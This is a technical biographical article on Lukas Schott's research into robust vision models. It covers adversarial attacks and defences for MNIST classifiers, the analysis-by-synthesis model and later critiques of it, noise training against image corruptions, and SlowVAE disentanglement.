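# Lukas Schott: Research on Robust and Generalizing Vision Models, from Tübingen to Industry

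## Early work and the Tübingen robustness group, 2015 to 2018

Lukas Schott is a machine learning researcher who studies why accurate image-recognition networks fail on images that differ from their training data, and how to make them more reliable. Schott earned a doctorate under Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen in Germany, then worked at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Schott is best known for "analysis by synthesis" (ABS), a 2018 classifier of handwritten digits designed to withstand deliberate tampering with the image.

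ML Anthology's *Schott, Lukas*, an index page, lists eleven publications between 2017 and 2025. Their affiliation lines and the university's records give these dates:

- 2017: Heidelberg University, the address of all four authors of the earliest paper on the list, by Wolf, Schott and colleagues (2017), *Learned Watershed*.
- 2018: University of Tübingen, the address that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, give for the ABS work.
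- By July 2021: an internship at Amazon while still at Tübingen, which Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, record in a note.
- 2021: the date in the university's record of the doctoral thesis, Schott (2021), *Selected inductive biases in neural networks to generalize beyond the training domain*, with Bethge as supervisor.
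- By early 2023: the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, Schott's address in a neuroscience paper by Bjerke, Schott and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Neural Coding on Latent Manifolds by Sharing Features and Dividing Ensembles*.

### Learned Watershed

The Heidelberg paper, written with Steffen Wolf, Ullrich Köthe and Fred Hamprecht, is about segmentation, the division of an image into separate objects, in this case nerve cells in electron microscope images. The classical watershed algorithm treats an image as a landscape in which likely boundaries are ridges. It starts from one marked pixel, or seed, in each object and floods outward. At each step it finds the lowest edge between a pixel that has a region and a neighbour that has none, and adds the neighbour to that region. Each pixel ends up with the seed from which water could reach it over the lowest pass. One gap in a ridge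 lets a region spill into the next cell, so a network that predicts boundaries pixel by pixel can be nearly right everywhere and still produce a bad segmentation. Wolf and colleagues used the errors in the finished flooding to train a network that sets the edge heights. For each wrongly assigned pixel, they compared the path the flood took with the path it should have taken, raised the first edge where the flood had broken through a true boundary, and lowered the first edge that had wrongly blocked the correct path. Their best version also fed the network the regions assigned so far, from which it could learn what shapes to expect. The network did not learn the seeds, which the team placed using the correct segmentation. On two-dimensional slices from CREMI, a public benchmark for tracing nerve cells, the rate of disagreement with the correct grouping of pixels fell from 0.085 for the strongest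 hand-tuned watershed to 0.082, and a measure of false mergers fell from 0.070 to 0.057. The gain is small except on mergers, and the team measured it on its own adaptation of the benchmark because the official contest scores whole volumes.

Two years later, *End-to-End Learned Random Walker for Seeded Image Segmentation* (2019) applied end-to-end training to another classical seeded method. By then, Schott had moved to Tübingen and was working on a different problem.

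### The group in Tübingen

Matthias Bethge's group came to machine learning from the study of the brain. Bethge is Professor for Computational Neuroscience and Machine Learning, and Swiss Re's profile gives robust vision and neural decision making as the main research focus. The lab's *Modeling brain representations & mechanistic interpretability* page includes a 2016 study of the cells that carry signals out of the mouse retina, and DeepLabCut, a 2018 tool for tracking body posture without markers. The lab now studies AI agents that keep learning after deployment.

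Even the ABS paper, which is about a digit classifier, lists neuroscience institutes among its affiliations, and a German Research Foundation programme called "Robust Vision" partly funded it. Schott and colleagues also judged success partly by human vision: they would consider the digit problem solved only if a model reached 99% accuracy and the altered images that fooled it also looked ambiguous to people. On this view, a network that mistakes an obvious 3 for an 8 has learned something other than what people see in a 3. The International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a graduate school, supported both Schott and Jonas Rauber, the paper's other first author.

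Wieland Brendel, a senior author alongside Bethge, had studied physics in Regensburg and completed a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris in 2014. Brendel joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher and became a team lead at the Tübingen AI Center in 2018, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where Brendel is now a fellow. Much of Brendel's work in these years focused on finding weaknesses in neural networks and their defences. In 2017 Brendel and Bethge published a critical comment on a "biologically inspired" defence for neural networks, and in 2018, with Rauber, they presented the Boundary Attack, a method for fooling a network without access to its internals.

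Rauber built Foolbox and released it with Brendel and Bethge in 2017. It is a Python toolbox that collects many attacks, so that a researcher can test a new defence against all of them. A later version, Foolbox Native, is listed among the joint papers on Brendel Group's *matthias bethge* page.

David Klindt, who often co-authored papers with Schott from 2021, worked closer to biology. Retinal neurons of one type compute the same function of the image, each at its own location. A model can therefore learn one function for each type and only a position and a few other numbers for each cell, provided it also learns which type each cell belongs to. Bjerke and colleagues credit this approach to a 2017 paper by Klindt and co-authors, and extend it to other brain areas.

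### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Two research teams described such examples for neural networks and other classifiers in 2013, and by 2017 it was well established that changes invisible to a person could turn a model's correct answer into almost any wrong one.

Researchers commonly define "slightly" in one of three ways. Images in MNIST, the standard dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If one pixel becomes 0.3 brighter and another 0.4 darker, the L0 norm of the change, which counts the changed pixels, is 2. The L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change, is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel, is 0.4.

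A change can be small under one of these norms and large under another. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 instead raises L0 to 784 and L2 to 2.8, but lowers L∞ to 0.1. Schott and colleagues tested models with limits of 12 pixels for L0, 1.5 for L2 and 0.3 for L∞. The two-pixel change exceeds only the L∞ limit, while the faint shift of the whole image exceeds the other two. So a claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it specifies the norm and the maximum size of the change.

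An attacker who knows the network's weights (researchers call this the white-box setting) can search for such changes efficiently. The network's error is a function of the pixels, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the error and ε the L∞ limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, pulls the image back inside the limit.

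### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a contest between two optimizers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The set S contains every change δ the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst images the attack can find. If the resulting error is close to zero, no permitted change fools the network.

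Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. To check this approximation, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same error, and none did much better than the rest. From this they conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that this experimental evidence does not rule out rare, worse examples that gradient methods fail to find.

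Their MNIST network kept 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, but their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept only 46%. They also found that the networks had to be considerably larger than they would need to be to classify unaltered images accurately. The team then published the models and invited others to break them. Schott and colleagues later reported in the ABS paper that the best outside attack had lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only to 88.79%, at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

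### How a defence can look robust without being robust

Most other defences did much worse. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls 2018 "a loud year for adversarial attacks and defenses", in large part because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had accepted many new defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of them worked by disrupting the attacker's gradients, so the usual way of finding adversarial examples failed even though the examples still existed.

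A made-up classifier that takes a single pixel as input shows how this happens. It answers "light" when the brightness is 0.5 or more and "dark" otherwise, with a confidence that changes smoothly in between. The input is 0.42, the right answer is "dark", and the attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.1. Without a defence, the gradient points toward higher brightness, the attacker follows it to 0.52, and the answer changes to "light".

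A defence that rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying turns the input of 0.42 into 0.4. An input of 0.421 also rounds to 0.4, so the output does not change and the gradient is exactly zero. With no gradient to follow, the attack stays at 0.42 and fails, and the model appears perfectly robust at this point. But the defence has made the model easier to fool, because a brightness of 0.46 rounds to 0.5. A change of 0.04 is now enough, where the undefended model needed 0.08.

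Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the image through the real defence but computing the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing, since its output is close to its input. This gives the attack a usable gradient from the classifier behind the rounding step, so it can make progress again. They call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Some defences hide gradients in other ways. If a defence alters the image at random, a gradient from a single draw is mostly noise, so the attacker averages over many draws. If it runs the image through a long loop of computation, the gradient can vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

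They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly with these techniques, within the limits each original paper had set. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven dropped to 0% accuracy. Defense-GAN, which redraws each digit with a generative network and passes the new image to an ordinary classifier, was only partly defeated and kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to imperfections in the generator that hindered the attack, and put the accuracy of the principle itself at 0%. Schott and colleagues saw a more basic weakness in every defence of this design, since each still relies on a final classifier that is as easy to fool as before, whereas their ABS model has no such classifier.

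Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that something is hiding the gradients:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
- an attack without access to the network beats one with full access;
- an attack with no size limit still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger limit does not help the attacker.

The rounding classifier fails the guessing test because about a third of random draws between 0.32 and 0.52 flip its answer. But passing all five tests proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later objected that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test. Any checklist has this problem, because an attacker needs only one success, so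 a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and the failure of one attack doesn't rule out the success of another.

The Tübingen tools were useful here because the Boundary Attack does not need gradients. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that leave the model wrong, so hiding a network's gradients does not protect it. Schott and colleagues ran this attack and the others in Foolbox on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, this time measuring changes in L2. A standard gradient attack needed a median change of 4.8 to fool the network. The Boundary Attack needed 1.4, only slightly more than the 1.1 needed to fool an undefended network.

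That is a warning sign on the checklist. Athalye and colleagues had found no hidden gradients in adversarial training, but they had tested the CIFAR10 version under L∞, the norm it was trained for. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5 for their MNIST network.

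## The analysis-by-synthesis model for MNIST and its later fate

The ABS model first appeared in May 2018, when Schott, Rauber and colleagues posted *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis*. They took the idea from the human visual cortex, which has many feedback connections whose function is still largely unclear. These connections may help check whether a first guess is consistent with the image. For example, a network might mistake a slightly altered photograph of a cat for a bus. If it had feedback connections that could generate what a bus should look like, it could compare that with the photograph and find no bus features, which would make the guess very unlikely.

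ICLR published the paper in 2019 as *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. The abstract no longer mentioned the cortex and instead criticized Mądry and colleagues' network. The first version of the model rounded every pixel to black or white and used a small extra network to weight the ten class scores. The published version drops the extra network and has two variants: ABS, which uses the original grey values, and Binary ABS, which rounds them.

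### The case that MNIST was unsolved

In the published abstract, Schott and colleagues make four criticisms of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which seemed to have solved the problem of robustness on MNIST. Many researchers also considered MNIST too easy to be interesting.

The first weakness is that the network is hardly robust outside L∞, the norm it was trained for. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on the median digit, compared with nine for an undefended network. The Boundary Attack had also shown that it was weak in L2. The second is that it confidently labels unrecognizable images as digits. The team started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave one digit a probability of 90%, and the resulting images looked nothing like digits.

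The third criticism is that the defence by Mądry and colleagues is, in the words of the abstract, "not much better" than rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network that rounds them first ignores most changes smaller than 0.5. Rounding alone raised the median L∞ distance of an ordinary network from 0.08 to 0.34, the same as for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The criticism is fair for the median, but it overstates how well rounding works at the usual limit of 0.3, where the network with rounding kept 64% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 88%. The last criticism is that the images that fool the adversarially trained network make little sense to people.

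### How the model classifies an image

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, directly. ABS learns p(x | y), a separate model of how the images of each digit arise, and reverses it with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y).

The ten digits are about equally common, so the winner is in effect the digit under which the image is most likely.

The likelihoods come from ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), one for each digit. A VAE has two halves. The decoder, G, turns a few hidden variables z (eight numbers here) into an image, and the encoder guesses which z could have produced a given image. The exact likelihood of an image would require a sum over every possible z, so a VAE works with a lower bound:

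log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)].

The first term measures how well the decoder can redraw x from the encoder's guess, q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from p(z), the standard normal distribution the VAE assumes for its hidden variables. A digit's model therefore scores well when it can redraw the image accurately from fairly typical hidden variables.

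The encoder is itself a neural network, and an attacker can fool it. Schott and colleagues therefore use it only in training. At test time they search for the best z directly, separately for each digit c:

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ C − K(z) − ‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² ].

Here K(z) is the penalty on the hidden variables, σ sets how much pixel noise the model allows for, and C is a constant. The search tries 8,000 random values of z, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 gradient steps. The model then applies a small correction to each class's score, a factor between 0.96 and 1.06 that the team tuned on the training data, and picks the digit with the highest score.

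Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. The result depends only on the differences between scores. An image that all ten models redraw terribly can still get a near-certain label, provided one of them is slightly less terrible than the rest. The team added a small constant η to prevent this:

p(y | x) = (exp(α ℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α ℓ_c) + η).

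For ABS, η is 0.000039. If the scaled score α ℓ is −5 for the best digit and −20 for the other nine, the confidence is 95%. If all ten scores then drop by 10, the output of an ordinary softmax doesn't change, but the confidence from the modified one falls to 10%, the same as a blind guess among ten digits. The order of the digits stays the same, so accuracy does too. When the team repeated the noise experiment on ABS, it found no confident predictions far from the data. The team gave the other networks the same modified softmax, each with its own constants, so the formula alone does not explain the difference.

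### The guaranteed radius

Because the score depends on a plain distance, a small change to the image can change it only so much, and this makes a proof possible. Let a be the L2 distance from the image to the true digit's best redrawing, which uses the hidden variables z*. Let d be the distance from the image to the nearest image that a rival digit's decoder can produce. An attacker changes the image by an L2 length of ε. The first distance can grow to at most a + ε, and the second can shrink to no less than d − ε (for ε up to d). This gives two bounds:

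true digit's score ≥ C − K(z*) − (a + ε)² / 2σ²,

rival's score ≤ C − K(0) − (d − ε)² / 2σ².

The rival's bound uses K(0) because the penalty is smallest when the hidden variables are all zero. The label is safe as long as the first bound stays above the second. Setting them equal, and using (d − ε)² − (a + ε)² = (d + a)(d − a − 2ε), gives

ε = (d − a)/2 − σ² [K(z*) − K(0)] / (d + a).

If the two penalties are equal, the safe radius is half the gap between the distances. With a = 3 and d = 6, it is 1.5, since a change of 1.5 in the worst direction brings both distances to 4.5. The second term reduces the radius for digits that need unusual hidden variables. The safe radius for the whole image is the smallest ε over the nine rivals, and no attack can succeed within it.

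The proof needs the true minimum d, but a numerical search may miss it. If the search overestimates d, the radius comes out too large, so Schott and colleagues describe their figures as estimates. They report a mean radius of 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS, compared with 0.48 in earlier work by Hein and Andriushchenko. A change of 0.69 is small: spread evenly over the image, it shifts each pixel by about 0.025. In L∞, the median guarantee was only 0.06.

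### What the attacks found

A successful attack shows that the safe radius is no larger than the change it made to the image. The team used Foolbox to run a wide range of attacks. Some added random noise, some transferred changes that had fooled an ordinary network, and some followed gradients. Where a model had no usable gradient, the attack estimated one by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. The team also ran the Boundary Attack and a new, related attack called the Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. They wrote another attack specifically for ABS. It picks the highest-scoring wrong digit, finds the model's best reconstruction of the image as that digit, and blends the image towards it in tiny steps.

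For each image, the team kept the smallest successful change found by any attack. The table gives the median size of these changes, followed by the model's accuracy when changes could be no larger than the limit in the column heading.

| Model | L2 (limit 1.5) | L∞ (limit 0.3) | L0 (limit 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Plain network with rounding | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
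| Mądry and colleagues | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

The abstract claims state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms, but that claim depends on the combined results of two models. ABS is clearly best in L2 and poor in L∞. Binary ABS has the largest median in L∞ and L0. In L2, however, it does slightly worse than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and worse than a simple comparison with stored training images, which reached a median of 1.5.

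The L∞ ranking also depends on the perturbation limit. At 0.3, the adversarially trained network leads Binary ABS by 88% to 77%, but it was trained with exactly that limit, and its accuracy falls steeply beyond it. Schott and colleagues report that Binary ABS would be far ahead at 0.35.

The smallest changes that fooled ABS often produced images near the border between two digits, as the team had hoped. The evidence for this is a set of sample images for the reader to judge, and nobody measured how people label them.

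The two versions of the paper also show how much such numbers depend on the attacks used. In the May 2018 version, the variant without rounding had 61% accuracy under the most damaging attack at the L∞ limit of 0.3, compared with 8% in the published paper. The model had changed somewhat in between, so better attacks may not account for the whole drop. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of gradients might give ABS an unfair advantage, and invited others to test it. Rauber provides a complete reimplementation in the public code repository *Analysis by Synthesis*, but notes that the paper's experiments ran on the original code.

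### Outside tests

An ABS model's score depends on a search for the best z, so an attacker needs to know how that z changes with the image. The ABS team's own attack treated z as fixed at each step. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) addressed this in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*. They let the search finish, moved a few steps back from the solution, ran those steps forward again and computed the gradient through them alone. Five steps were enough for a usable gradient.

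Chen and colleagues tested their own ABS classifier, which distinguished 3s from 5s. With eight hidden variables, their attack needed an average L2 change of 4.85, compared with 6.16 for the earlier attack. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so these figures are about 2.4 and 3.1 on the scale used above. The original evaluation had therefore probably somewhat overstated ABS's robustness, though a test on only two digits can't show by how much. Despite their paper's title, they concluded that ABS was still about as robust as adversarial training.

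Chen and colleagues trace the remaining weakness to "holes" in the space of hidden variables, regions where a VAE can draw the wrong digit. With 32 hidden variables instead of eight, the required change fell from 4.85 to 3.90, because the larger VAE for 3s was flexible enough to draw a passable 5. Restricting the search to common values of z brought no significant gain. A better generator can therefore make a worse classifier, which is a difficulty for anyone hoping to extend the method from digits to photographs.

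Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The usual tests rest on the assumption that a small change never alters the right answer, and the researchers looked for small changes that do. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it. In the L0 version, it copied only some clusters of the differing pixels. Forty people labelled the results. In L0, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images, and the median successful change was 25 pixels. The program worked less often in L∞, but one of the researchers also edited a set of images by hand, and at a limit of 0.4, 88% of these met the same 70% threshold for a new digit.

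A good classifier should change its answer on these images, and the robust ones often did not. On the L0 images that people relabelled, the undefended network matched their labels 80% of the time, ABS 58% and Binary ABS 47%. On the program's L∞ images with a limit of 0.4, the figures were 51%, 18% and 8%, although Binary ABS had 60% accuracy at that limit by the usual measure. Tramèr and colleagues tested only some dozens of relabelled images per norm, so the percentages are rough, but the ranking probably holds.

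Binary ABS withstood changes of up to 36 pixels on the median digit, but 25 pixels can be enough to turn one digit into another, so some of the robustness in the table is a failure to respond to a real change. Schott and colleagues had themselves called all three norms poor measures of what people see, and had asked that a robust model's errors fall on images that also make people hesitate. Tramèr and colleagues applied a similar standard, and ABS did not meet it.

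### From digits to photographs

In the published paper, the team acknowledged that using one VAE per class is slow and scales poorly to many classes. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. The team hoped that better generative models would help.

In 2020, An Ju and David Wagner extended ABS to more complex images with E-ABS. Ju's Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, describes the progress as a move from simple digits to "structured colored images" and names two obstacles. One is that generators can be powerful enough to draw images from outside their training data, a problem Chen and colleagues had found. The other is that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Ju proposed remedies for both.

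Also in 2020, Fetaya and co-authors reported that generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 had to trade accuracy against the quality of their likelihoods. They found that even a half-and-half blend of two photographs, which is meaningless as an image, got a higher likelihood than either original.

Schott returned to the question with a much stronger generator in a workshop paper, *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021). The generator was a score-based model, now better known as a diffusion model, which learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. A deterministic version of the process also yields the likelihood of a given image. Training one model per digit had worked on MNIST, but here each model had only a tenth of the data and overfitted, so the team trained a single network that takes the class label as an extra input. To classify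 an image, it computes the likelihood under each of the ten labels and picks the label with the highest.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 95.04%, nearly matching the 95.42% of a comparable ordinary network. The best earlier generative classifier in the comparison reached 92.90%. The likelihoods were also good, so the trade-off that Fetaya and co-authors had described was not inevitable.

The robustness was gone, however. The team ran projected gradient descent against the model on only 216 images, because a single gradient took about 90 minutes to compute. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2, the attack made the model misclassify every image. The best adversarially trained network of the time kept at least 66% accuracy under either limit. On ordinary image corruptions, the new classifier beat the comparable network only on noise, which it had learned to remove.

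Zimmermann and colleagues' model was vulnerable even though it correctly gave blended photographs lower likelihoods than the originals, which ruled out one explanation. They left two others open. Euclidean distance, on which the ABS guarantee rests, may suit MNIST but fail on photographs. Alternatively, a robust generative classifier may need to have few hidden variables, as Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest, whereas a score-based model has as many as the image has values. Under either explanation, the success of ABS owed a good deal to the simplicity of handwritten digits.

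Later work has mostly used diffusion models in other ways. The best known is purification, in which a diffusion model cleans the image before it goes to an ordinary classifier, much as Defense-GAN tried to do. Early results looked comparable to those of adversarial training. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later tests showed that the gains had been overestimated. The cleaning step is random, which can hide the gradient. In one evaluation that controlled for the randomness, accuracy under attack fell to 16.8%.

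Generative classifiers still have some supporters. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) states that diffusion-based classifiers make errors similar to people's, rely less on misleading correlations, and are adversarially robust, citing work from 2024 for the last claim. The robustness claim is hard to reconcile with the 0% reported in 2021 and, given the experience with purification, needs especially careful testing.

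Adversarial training still gives the best robustness on photographs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that all the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, use it. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tried a method that needs less computation, training small classifiers on the internal features of an existing diffusion model. These classifiers resisted attacks to a meaningful degree but remained less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. The 2026 paper combines the two approaches by adversarially training a network on synthetic images from diffusion models and also training it to match diffusion models' internal features. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier runs without a generative model, so it avoids the slow search that ABS needed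 for every image.

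## Image corruptions, disentanglement and generalization, 2020 to 2023

The ABS model was built to handle image changes that an attacker chooses. Most changes in camera images have other causes, such as snow, an out-of-focus lens, or an object that is closer than any in the training photographs. In three papers published between 2020 and 2022, Schott and co-authors looked for ways to make models cope with such changes and measured how badly existing methods fail to do so.

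### Training with noise

Researchers call noise, blur, fog and similar changes to an image common corruptions. The benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 of them, each at five strengths, to the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, classifies 76.1% of the clean photographs correctly but only 39.2% of the corrupted ones.

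Earlier studies had found that adding noise to training images did little to make models more robust, or helped only against the noise used in training. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that the strength of the noise matters a great deal. They further trained a pretrained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Mixing several weaker strengths gave worse results on blur, weather and digital artefacts.

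Training with Gaussian noise of the right strength raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 49.4%. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise. The benefit carried over to other types of corruption but was much smaller there. Without the benchmark's three noise corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. These figures imply that accuracy on the noise corruptions roughly doubled, from about 27% to 59%.

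The team then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, the generator, which learns to make the classifier fail. The contest has the same shape as adversarial training:

min over θ of max over φ of the average of L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ drawn from generator φ.

The generator turns random numbers into noise, one pixel at a time, and the team scales the result to a fixed L2 length. Unlike the attacker in adversarial training, the generator does not receive the image as input. The median L2 length needed to make the original ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 39 for Gaussian noise and 16 for the learned noise.

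The two networks train in alternation. Rusak and colleagues filled a fifth of each batch with noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier would not forget how to handle it. Without this step, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about two percentage points lower. They also restarted the generator from scratch at regular intervals, because it could get stuck on one kind of noise. After training, Gaussian noise had to reach a length of 137 to fool the classifier, and noise from newly trained generators had to reach 95.

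In a variant of the generator, neighbouring pixels influence each other within a 3-by-3 square. The resulting noise forms small blobs that look a little like snow, and the classifier trained on this noise did better on the snow corruption. The table compares these methods with two others. One trains on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture a less reliable cue. The other, AugMix, chains and blends many image manipulations.

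| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean photographs | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, tuned | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Generator, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Generator, 3-by-3 noise | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| 3-by-3 generator and repainted photographs | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

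On corruptions other than noise, the generator barely improves on well-tuned Gaussian noise. The best combination performs about as well as AugMix on these corruptions, but it loses more than three points on clean photographs. The simple Gaussian noise baseline is a more useful finding than the generator.

Rusak and colleagues also found that adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples, reduced accuracy on corrupted images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the standard network, with the largest losses on fog and contrast. Two earlier studies had reported gains, but on smaller datasets. In his doctoral thesis, Schott cites later work by Kireev and colleagues in which adversarial training with a looser measure of distance improved results on corruptions, except on fog. Training with the generator helped slightly against adversarial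 examples. It raised accuracy under a tiny L∞ attack of 0.001 from 18.1% to 28.6%, compared with 58.5% for adversarial training.

All of this concerns artificial corruptions. Schott points out in the thesis that networks can perform very differently on two kinds of noise that people can barely tell apart, so a good score on computer-generated rain does not guarantee good performance in real rain.

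### Finding the factors behind an image

Disentanglement aims for a representation in which each coordinate stands for one of the few factors assumed to produce an image, such as an object's shape, size or position. A model with such a representation might recognize a large heart after training only on small hearts and large squares, because it would represent size and shape separately.

Single images do not determine the factors. A VAE assumes that its hidden variables follow a standard normal distribution, which stays the same when rotated. If the true factors are horizontal and vertical position, a model whose two coordinates run along the diagonals can generate exactly the same images with the same probabilities, so no amount of data will show that its axes are wrong. Researchers say that the factors are not identifiable.

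Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, looked for the missing information in video. They collected more than 300,000 frame-to-frame changes in the position and area of objects, from YouTube clips and from street scenes recorded for research on self-driving cars. Most changes were close to zero and a few were very large. The team described them with the family of curves

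p(change) ∝ exp(−λ |change|^α).

An α of 2 gives a Gaussian curve, and an α of 1 gives a Laplace curve. Smaller values give a sparser distribution, with a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. The measured changes fitted an α of about 0.5.

Sparseness determines which axes are correct, as a small example shows. If an object moves two units to the right, a model with the correct axes records the change as (2, 0), and a model with axes turned by 45 degrees records it as (1.41, 1.41). Both have a Euclidean length of 2. Under a Gaussian distribution, the probability depends only on that length, so it is the same for both models. Under a Laplace distribution, it depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second. The movement is therefore about 2.3 times as probable with the correct axes when λ = 1, and about 140 times as probable when λ = 6, the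 value the team used.

A truly diagonal movement has the reverse effect, since the turned model would record it as (2, 0). The correct axes do better overall only if movements along them are more common than diagonal ones. This holds when each factor changes sparsely and independently of the others, because large changes in two factors then rarely coincide.

The resulting model, SlowVAE, trains on pairs of neighbouring frames, x₁ and x₂. It maximizes

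E_q[log p(x₁, x₂ | z₁, z₂)] − KL[q(z₁ | x₁) ‖ p(z₁)] − γ E_q[KL[q(z₂ | x₂) ‖ p(z₂ | z₁)]].

The first two terms come from the ordinary VAE. The third, which is new, penalizes hidden variables for the second frame that are improbable under the Laplace curve, given the first frame. Klindt and colleagues chose the Laplace curve over the better-fitting α of 0.5 because it gives a simple formula. They set γ to 10 on every dataset, although the expression is a true lower bound on the likelihood only when γ is at most 1. Once trained, the model requires only single images.

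The paper's theorem concerns an idealized version of this model. It assumes that:

- different factor values always give different images;
- the factors are independent, and normally distributed in the first frame;
- their changes follow the curve above with an α below 2, and the model uses the correct α and λ;
- the model reproduces the distribution of image pairs exactly.

Under these conditions the learned coordinates are the true factors, except for their order and signs. This ambiguity is unavoidable, because nothing in a video determines whether position should be the first coordinate or the fourth, or whether rightward counts as positive. Earlier proofs left more ambiguity, such as an unknown distortion of each factor.

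The proof assumes that a function h maps the true factors to the learned ones. This function must preserve vector lengths to reproduce the first frames. To reproduce the pairs, it must also preserve the distance between the two frames, measured as a sum of absolute differences. A 45-degree rotation preserves lengths but can change this distance. Only coordinate swaps and sign flips preserve both.

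In practice, every one of these assumptions is doubtful. A square rotated by 90 degrees gives the same image. Factors in real video also depend on one another, since a pedestrian walking towards the camera changes in size and position together. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and treat the theorem as a guide, so their argument relies heavily on the experiments.

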